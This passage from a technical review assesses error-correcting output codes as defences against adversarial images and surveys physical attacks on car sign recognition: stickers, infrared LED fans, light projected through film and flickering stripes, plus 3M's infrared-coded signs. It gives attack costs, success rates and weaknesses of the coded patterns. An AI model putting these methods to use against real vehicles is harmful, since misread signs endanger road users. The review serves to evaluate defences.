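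On CIFAR-10, their network had 30 output bits and classified 85.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. They report 71.6% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.04, compared with 63.1% for a 16-bit version of Verma and Swami's defence. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a version with 80 output bits had 36.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary network.

Comparisons with other results suggest that this attack was too weak. Verma and Swami measured 51.5% accuracy for their own 16-bit network at the smaller limit of ε = 0.031, so Song and colleagues' attack did less damage even though it was allowed to change the inputs more. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of the same type of network to below 5%.

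Song and colleagues' figures for their own network also conflict with each other. In a separate experiment at ε = 0.03, the network's accuracy under attack was only 59.6%. Every picture allowed at ε = 0.03 is also allowed at ε = 0.04, so the true accuracy at 0.04 cannot be higher than 59.6% for the same network and test pictures. Song and colleagues followed some of the precautions that Tramèr and colleagues recommend, such as avoiding an unstable logarithm. But they computed the gradient through the function that squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1, which may have weakened their attack.

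The source of the reported gain is also unclear. In a ten-bit version, removing the term meant to keep the classifiers different lowered accuracy under attack from 41.2% to 17.0%. Song and colleagues note that this term works like label smoothing, a common training technique that discourages a network from being completely certain. Much of the effect may therefore come from the smoothing rather than the code's ability to correct errors.

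They also tried combining the code with adversarial training, again on CIFAR10 at ε = 0.03:

| Output | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| Coded network, 30 bits | 59.6% | 69.4% |

If the table's figures are accurate, the code improves robustness more than adversarial training does, and the two together improve it most. But if the attack overestimates the coded network's robustness, it does so in both cells of the bottom row, and the table cannot show how much the code adds to adversarial training.

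Song and colleagues also consider codes with more than two symbols. With q symbols, each classifier sorts the pictures into q groups. A larger alphabet allows more distance between codewords, as it does on the coded road sign. However, each classifier then has to learn more about the original classes, up to log q units of information instead of log 2. They expect this to improve ordinary accuracy but make the network easier to attack. The coded sign does not have this drawback, because only the number of altered symbols matters there.

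Gupta and Amin (2021), in *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, instead treat the choice of columns as an optimisation problem. For ten classes, they choose at most 20 of the 511 possible columns. Each chosen column must differ enough from every other, and from every other with its bits flipped. A solver finds a selection that meets this condition and has the largest possible minimum distance between rows. For 20 columns, the solver proves that this maximum is 10, so the code can correct up to four wrong bits.

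They trained each binary classifier individually, with no adversarial training. On CIFAR10, the system kept 16.48% accuracy at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031). They report 0.27% for a single multiclass network with the same code in its final layer, while a one-versus-all code with individually trained classifiers kept 0.0%. The code and the separate training both seem to matter, as they did in Verma and Swami's table, but they protect much less here.

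Gupta and Amin's results on digits are evidence against minimum distance as an explanation. They compared their code, in which every pair of codewords differs in exactly 10 positions, with a randomly generated code with distances ranging from 8 to 14. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Code | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.2 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, all distances 10 | 83.6% | 30.0% | 4.8% | 16.5% |
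| Random, distances 8 to 14 | 84.1% | 43.5% | 16.3% | 11.6% |

On MNIST, the code with the smaller minimum distance held up better. Gupta and Amin suggest that classes that look alike need codewords farther apart, so the best code depends on the data. Their method can account for this, but it requires a measure of how similar two classes of pictures are, which they describe as a research problem in itself.

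Gupta and Amin designed their attack to avoid the fault that Tramèr and colleagues had found, by computing the gradient from the same class scores that they used to make predictions. Even so, accuracy on CIFAR10 follows an odd pattern, falling from 76% on unaltered pictures to 24% at ε = 2/255, but then only to 19% at 4/255 and 16% at 8/255. Such a small further drop can mean that the attack has stopped finding useful gradients for some pictures, and Gupta and Amin recommend more tests with attacks that use only the network's outputs. Their system also misclassifies almost a quarter of unaltered pictures, whereas they note that modern networks misclassify about one in twenty.

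### A separate network for every bit

In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested the effect of shared features directly by comparing networks in which four output bits, two output bits or none shared their early layers. This comparison used no adversarial training. They attacked 2,000 CIFAR10 pictures with several versions of a gradient attack, including adaptive ones based on the work of Tramèr and colleagues. The table shows accuracy under the most successful attack at ε = 0.031.

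| Code | Four bits share layers | Two bits share layers | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, minimum distance 8 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 bits, minimum distance 16 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |

The left column resembles Verma and Swami's design, and its low accuracy agrees with the result of Tramèr and colleagues. From left to right, the code stays the same but the classifiers have less in common, and accuracy under attack rises steadily. From top to bottom, the minimum distance doubles, which helps a little when the classifiers share layers but makes no useful difference when they are independent. In a second test, which limited the Euclidean size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, accuracy with independent classifiers was 20.9% for the longer code and 27.0% for the shorter one.

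Training networks independently is not enough without the code either. Philippon and Gagné also trained 16 separate ordinary networks and averaged their answers. That ensemble correctly classified 90.9% of unaltered pictures but less than 1% under attack. Its networks all learned the same ten-class task, whereas the classifiers in the coded version learned 16 different ways of dividing the classes. The gain therefore seems to come from giving independent networks different tasks. The code matrix provides those tasks, but its minimum distance explains little of the improvement.

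These results contradict those of Song and colleagues, who found that sharing layers improved accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 71.6%. They thought that separate classifiers had too many adjustable parameters and fitted the training pictures too closely. The two teams used different networks, so their findings could both be true, but the disagreement is more likely due to the strength of the attacks, because a weak attack can make a network with shared layers look far safer than it is. In Philippon and Gagné's tests, a standard attack left the 32-bit network with shared layers at 25.5% accuracy, and the best adaptive attack left it at 3.3%.

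The 26.4% for independent classifiers may also be too high. It comes from the designers' own tests, which used untargeted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had to target each wrong class separately to reduce the accuracy of Verma and Swami's network from just under 20% to below 5%. The 26.4% is also the accuracy left by the best single attack. An attacker who could try every version of the attack on each picture would fool at least as many pictures, and probably more.

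Even if the figure is right, independent classifiers still do much worse than adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy at the same ε in Verma and Swami's tests. They also require more computation, because each output bit has its own network, here with 11 convolutional layers. The 16-bit version was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 85.8% compared with 88.5% for the version in which four bits share layers.

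Philippon and Gagné therefore combined the code with adversarial training. The usual approach, which Song and colleagues followed, is to generate adversarial pictures against the whole system and train every binary classifier on them. But with a minimum distance of 8, misleading four of the 16 classifiers can be enough to fool the system. The other twelve may therefore train on pictures that were never aimed at them and learn little about resisting attack. Philippon and Gagné instead generate separate adversarial pictures for each classifier. They report that this makes the coded system more robust to adaptive attacks than it is without adversarial training. The code's role is to keep the classifiers' tasks different.

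## Physical tests of signs, cameras and machine-readable codes

The coded-sign model assumes that the car finds the pattern, that noise corrupts each symbol independently, and that every symbol takes an attacker the same effort to change. The closest evidence on these assumptions comes from attacks on ordinary signs and a few road trials of infrared codes.

### Stickers on ordinary signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked two sign classifiers they had built. They photographed signs from different distances and angles, then computed a single pattern that would fool the network on average across all the photographs. They limited the pattern to printable colours and graffiti-shaped areas so that it would not look suspicious.

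Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made one classifier label it "speed limit 45" in every stationary test. In video from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph, the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

Eykholt and colleagues cut the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures partly at random instead, the share classified as "speed limit 45" fell to about 70%, though 90% were still misclassified. A real car has to find the sign by itself. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that networks that find signs themselves resisted such attacks at the time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader under real driving conditions.

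### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Irvine, ran a broader test of commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States, putting stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to keep the cars from recognising the signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two public networks, using three published methods. This gave six versions of the attack for each sign, and they drove past each version three times at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park.

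| Car | Versions that hid the stop sign | Versions that hid the speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Car does not read this sign |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Car does not read this sign | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Car does not read this sign | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked on all three drives, and one of them used Eykholt and colleagues' method. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods. Three drives are too few to rule out an attack that works only sometimes, because one with a 60% success rate would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, so the results show that some car models are more vulnerable than others, but not which ones.

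They also found that three of the four cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car has to prevent recognition throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to work only once. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Wang says this made spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

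A coded-sign reader with this kind of memory could turn a rare decoding error into a lasting one. Suppose an attacker changes two symbols of the seven-symbol code, leaving it three symbols away from the codeword of a chosen wrong sign. At 10% noise, the car reads that wrong sign in about 2.8% of pictures and the true sign in 60%. If the noise is independent in each picture, at least one of 50 pictures gives the wrong sign with 76% probability. A car that acts on any single reading would therefore usually act on the wrong sign, but it would almost always be right if it kept the most frequent reading instead.

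### Attacks with light

Road users and maintenance crews can see stickers, but several newer attacks use light that is invisible to people. Many cameras also record near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) used reflections of an infrared laser to make cars misread signs. Their proposed method for recognising these reflections detected 96% of their attacks.

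In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues printed a pattern of squares on transparent film and shone an infrared torch through it onto a sign. The equipment cost less than US$50, took tens of seconds to set up, and was small enough to hide behind a bush. Unlike the earlier laser attacks, this one could make the classifier give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Success rates reached 100% in some conditions, and the tests included a car moving at up to 30 km/h.

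In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a small fan carrying infrared LEDs in front of a sign. The spinning blades are almost transparent to a passer-by, but a camera with a long enough exposure records a bright circle or sectors of one. They tested 12 networks at distances of 5 to 20 metres. One network misclassified the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance in the main test. Most of the others classified it correctly at 5 metres but misclassified it at 15 or 20 metres. In an indoor car park, with the car driving at up to 10 km/h, the networks misclassified 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the network and the run.

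This attack works only in dim light, because camera exposures in bright daylight are too short for it. An infrared filter on the camera stopped it completely. Zimmer and colleagues point out that many car makers leave such filters out because they cost money and reduce the camera's visibility in the dark.

The attacker can also switch the LEDs on remotely for a single car. That would weaken a defence that compares reports from many cars, since all the others would see a normal sign.

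Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, used visible light that flickers too fast for people to notice. Many car cameras have a rolling shutter, which records a picture row by row, so an LED that changes colour during the exposure leaves coloured stripes across the sign in the picture. Their system, GhostStripe, tracks the approaching car and adjusts the flicker to keep the stripes on the sign. It made the classifier give wrong answers in up to 94% of frames on an outdoor test site. A version that produces a wrong answer chosen by the attacker reached 97%, but it needs a sensor clipped to the power wire of the car's camera. A camera that exposes all rows at once would not record such stripes.

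### Road trials of infrared codes

The manufacturer 3M has tested coded signs on a public road. *"Invisible" 2D Bar Code to Enable Machine Readability of Road Signs* (Snyder, Dunn and colleagues, 2018) describes a film that drivers can see through but blocks most infrared light at wavelengths above about 900 nanometres (nm). The film is laid over reflective sign sheeting and appears as dark cells to a camera that reads at 940 nm, while the sign looks normal to people.

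The patterns use Reed-Solomon codes like those of Sayin and colleagues, but with symbols of 8 bits instead of 3. One layout has large cells that a car can read from far away and small cells for extra details, and another has cells of a single size. We worked out their properties from the numbers of message and correction symbols:

| Pattern | Code | Possible messages | Symbol errors corrected | Random strings accepted |
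|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M, large cells | [5, 1, 5]_256 | 256 | 2 | 0.015% |
| 3M, small cells | [11, 5, 7]_256 | 1.1 trillion | 3 | 0.001% |
| 3M, single size | [12, 6, 7]_256 | 281 trillion | 3 | 0.001% |
| Sayin and colleagues | [7, 3, 5]_8 | 512 | 2 | 26.3% |

Random damage to one of 3M's patterns would almost never produce a false reading. But an attacker who knows the code needs to change only three symbols in the large-cell code, or four in the others, to cause a decoding error.

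In summer 2017, 3M put up 15 signs with the single-size layout in a construction zone on Interstate 75 near Detroit. Snyder and colleagues put the test stretch at about 4 km, while slides from 3M (2018) put it at 12 miles. The test car carried a 940 nm lamp and a camera that blocked other wavelengths, and drove at 35 to 90 km/h. The first version of the system could read signs from an average of 36 metres by day and 37 at night. After improvements to the software and materials, this rose to 95 metres by day and 86 at night.

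At 90 km/h, a car covers 95 metres in 3.8 seconds. Snyder and colleagues suggest that a range of 50 metres may be enough on city streets but aim for 150 metres on fast roads. The main limit on range is the size of the cells in the camera image, where each cell must be at least two pixels wide. By our calculation, the cells of the tested signs were about 5 cm wide and covered 2.5 pixels at 95 metres. To keep that resolution at 150 metres with the same camera, the pattern would have to be about 88 cm wide instead of 56 cm.

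By the same calculation, the distance at which a sign must be readable limits how much data it can carry. The tested pattern has 96 bits, but the signed, location-specific pattern estimated earlier needs 1,336. In the same area, the signed pattern would be readable from only about 25 metres, which a car at 90 km/h covers in one second. A sign could put its class in large cells, to be readable from further away, and the signature in small ones, but the car would then have to rely on an unverified class until it was close enough to check the signature.

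Snyder and colleagues all worked for 3M. They do not report what share of symbols the camera misread, or any attempt to tamper with the signs. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Testing of New Technology for Traffic Signs Shows Great Promise* describes a demonstration of 3M's technology for uses such as warning wrong-way drivers, but gives no measurements. 3M also supplied ten traffic barrels with embedded barcodes for the Michigan work zone, according to ForConstructionPros' *How Connected Vehicles Make Work Zones Safer*.

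Karaaslan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Vehicular Messages from Smart Road Signs*, propose machine-readable signs for rural areas with poor wireless coverage. A sign could describe the layout of an intersection, warn of roadworks, or help warn drivers who are about to run a red light. They list "invulnerability to third-party alterations" among the advantages, but error correction alone cannot provide this because it does not stop substitution attacks.

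### What light could do to an infrared codeword

An infrared filter would protect an ordinary camera from infrared attacks but would also keep the car from reading the code. A reader like 3M's can instead block everything except a narrow band around 940 nm. This would probably stop Kühr and colleagues' LEDs, which emit at 860 nm, and GhostStripe's visible light. An attacker could switch to 940 nm LEDs, since the reader itself needs a lamp of that wavelength.

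Projected light may have less effect on 3M's signs than on ordinary ones. The dark cells let through only about 1.5% of the infrared light, so very little would reach the reflective sheeting behind them and return to the camera. The sheeting also reflects light back towards its source, so light from a roadside projector would return towards the projector rather than the car. Some light would scatter from the surface of the film, and only a test could show whether this is enough to change a reading.

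A display that emits its own light in front of the sign avoids both obstacles. Kühr and colleagues' largest display is 30 cm across and would cover about 27 cells of the tested pattern. Each symbol takes up eight cells, so the display would almost certainly affect at least four symbols, and the code can correct only three. This would happen at almost any position over the pattern. The attack on an ordinary sign depends on careful placement, since a badly placed display rarely fooled the networks at short range.

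The result would usually be an unreadable sign rather than a false reading. The prototype can show only circles and sectors, and a string produced without regard to the code has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of being decodable. Producing a chosen codeword would require a display that can light individual cells.

An attacker who shines light on a sign can turn dark cells bright but cannot directly turn bright cells dark. To replace one codeword completely, the attacker would need another that is bright everywhere the original is bright. A designer could rule this out by using only codewords with the same number of bright cells, because turning any dark cell bright would produce too many. This would leave fewer codewords for signs, and it would not stop an attacker who also covers bright cells with infrared-blocking film.

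### When all changes cost the same

The road-sign game penalises the attacker for each symbol changed, which is unrealistic for someone who sticks a printed false pattern over the sign. The penalty does not fit Zimmer and colleagues' film either, because printing many squares costs no more than printing one.

Suppose the attacker pays a fixed cost K for any change, however large. As before, G is the gain from a misread sign, C is the penalty for an alert, and π_j is the probability of an alert after j corrected errors. Without noise, the attacker's net gain is

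- G − K for replacing the whole codeword, and
- G − K − C × π_j for stopping j symbols short of it.

A partial replacement is never better for the attacker than a complete one, which leaves no errors for the car to correct. The attack is therefore worthwhile whenever G is larger than K, whatever the minimum distance or the alert rule. When each changed symbol had a cost, an attacker of the seven-symbol code needed a gain of more than five times that cost.

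Minimum distance still matters against attackers who cannot freely replace the whole pattern, such as someone who can only add light. An authority would have to decide what kinds of attackers to expect before using the game's cost terms.

### Finding the pattern

Minimum distance does not protect the marks that the software uses to find and align the pattern. 3M's tested layout has 19 such cells around its edge, and Snyder and colleagues kept the number low to leave more room for data. QR codes have a similar weakness, since their error correction does not cover the large squares that a scanner uses to find the code.

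In their game, Sayin and colleagues assume that the car always reports an unreadable sign, which gives the attacker little reason to destroy one. But a car that never finds the code's pattern may fall back on its image classifier without reporting anything, so the attacker avoids the penalty. To prevent this, the car would need another reason to expect a code, such as a map of coded signs or a rule that every stop sign must have one.

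The results from commercial cars suggest that completely hiding a coded sign would still take some effort. If the car photographs the sign dozens of times as it approaches, a single successful reading could be enough. But covering the locating cells affects every picture, so this attack does not have to succeed by chance each time.

### Whether symbol errors are independent

Sayin and colleagues use one symbol error rate for all pictures of a sign, but the Michigan results suggest that the rate depends strongly on distance. A car 150 metres away could not read the tested signs, while most readings succeeded at some point below 100 metres. The distance at which a reading succeeded also varied, with a spread of 16 metres by day even for the improved system. The error rate therefore changes as a car approaches a sign. All the symbols in a picture also share the same distance, focus and lighting.

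Bright light can also affect symbols it does not cover. In Kühr and colleagues' tests, the camera reduced its exposure when the LEDs were on, which darkened the rest of the picture. A lamp next to a coded sign might likewise make bright cells look dark, although a code reader could compensate by comparing each cell with its neighbours.

Suppose nine pictures in ten have a symbol error rate of 5%, and the tenth, blurred or badly lit, has a rate of 55%. The average is 10%, as in many of Sayin and colleagues' examples. The seven-symbol code would fail to recover the true sign in 8.8% of pictures, compared with 2.6% if every picture had a 10% error rate.

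The model also assumes that a corrupted symbol is equally likely to take any wrong value. But added light favours values with more bright cells, and an opaque sticker favours values with more dark ones. Some wrong codewords are therefore more likely than others. The probability of a false reading depends on which cells are affected, but the game includes only the number of symbols that differ.

A road authority could collect the missing data fairly easily, because a Reed-Solomon decoder already identifies the symbols it has to correct. A test car could record these for every picture, together with the distance, weather and time of day. The authority could then calculate how often untouched signs need one, two or more corrections, and use those frequencies to set the alert probabilities.

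Neither the Michigan trial nor Sayin and colleagues' numerical examples tested the game-based alert rule on a road. A road test would need many more readings than the 48 that 3M reports for the improved system by day. If an alert rule raised no false alarms in those 48 readings, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. A rate of 0.07% would keep false warnings to one a month, but showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that would take about 4,300 independent readings with no false alarms.
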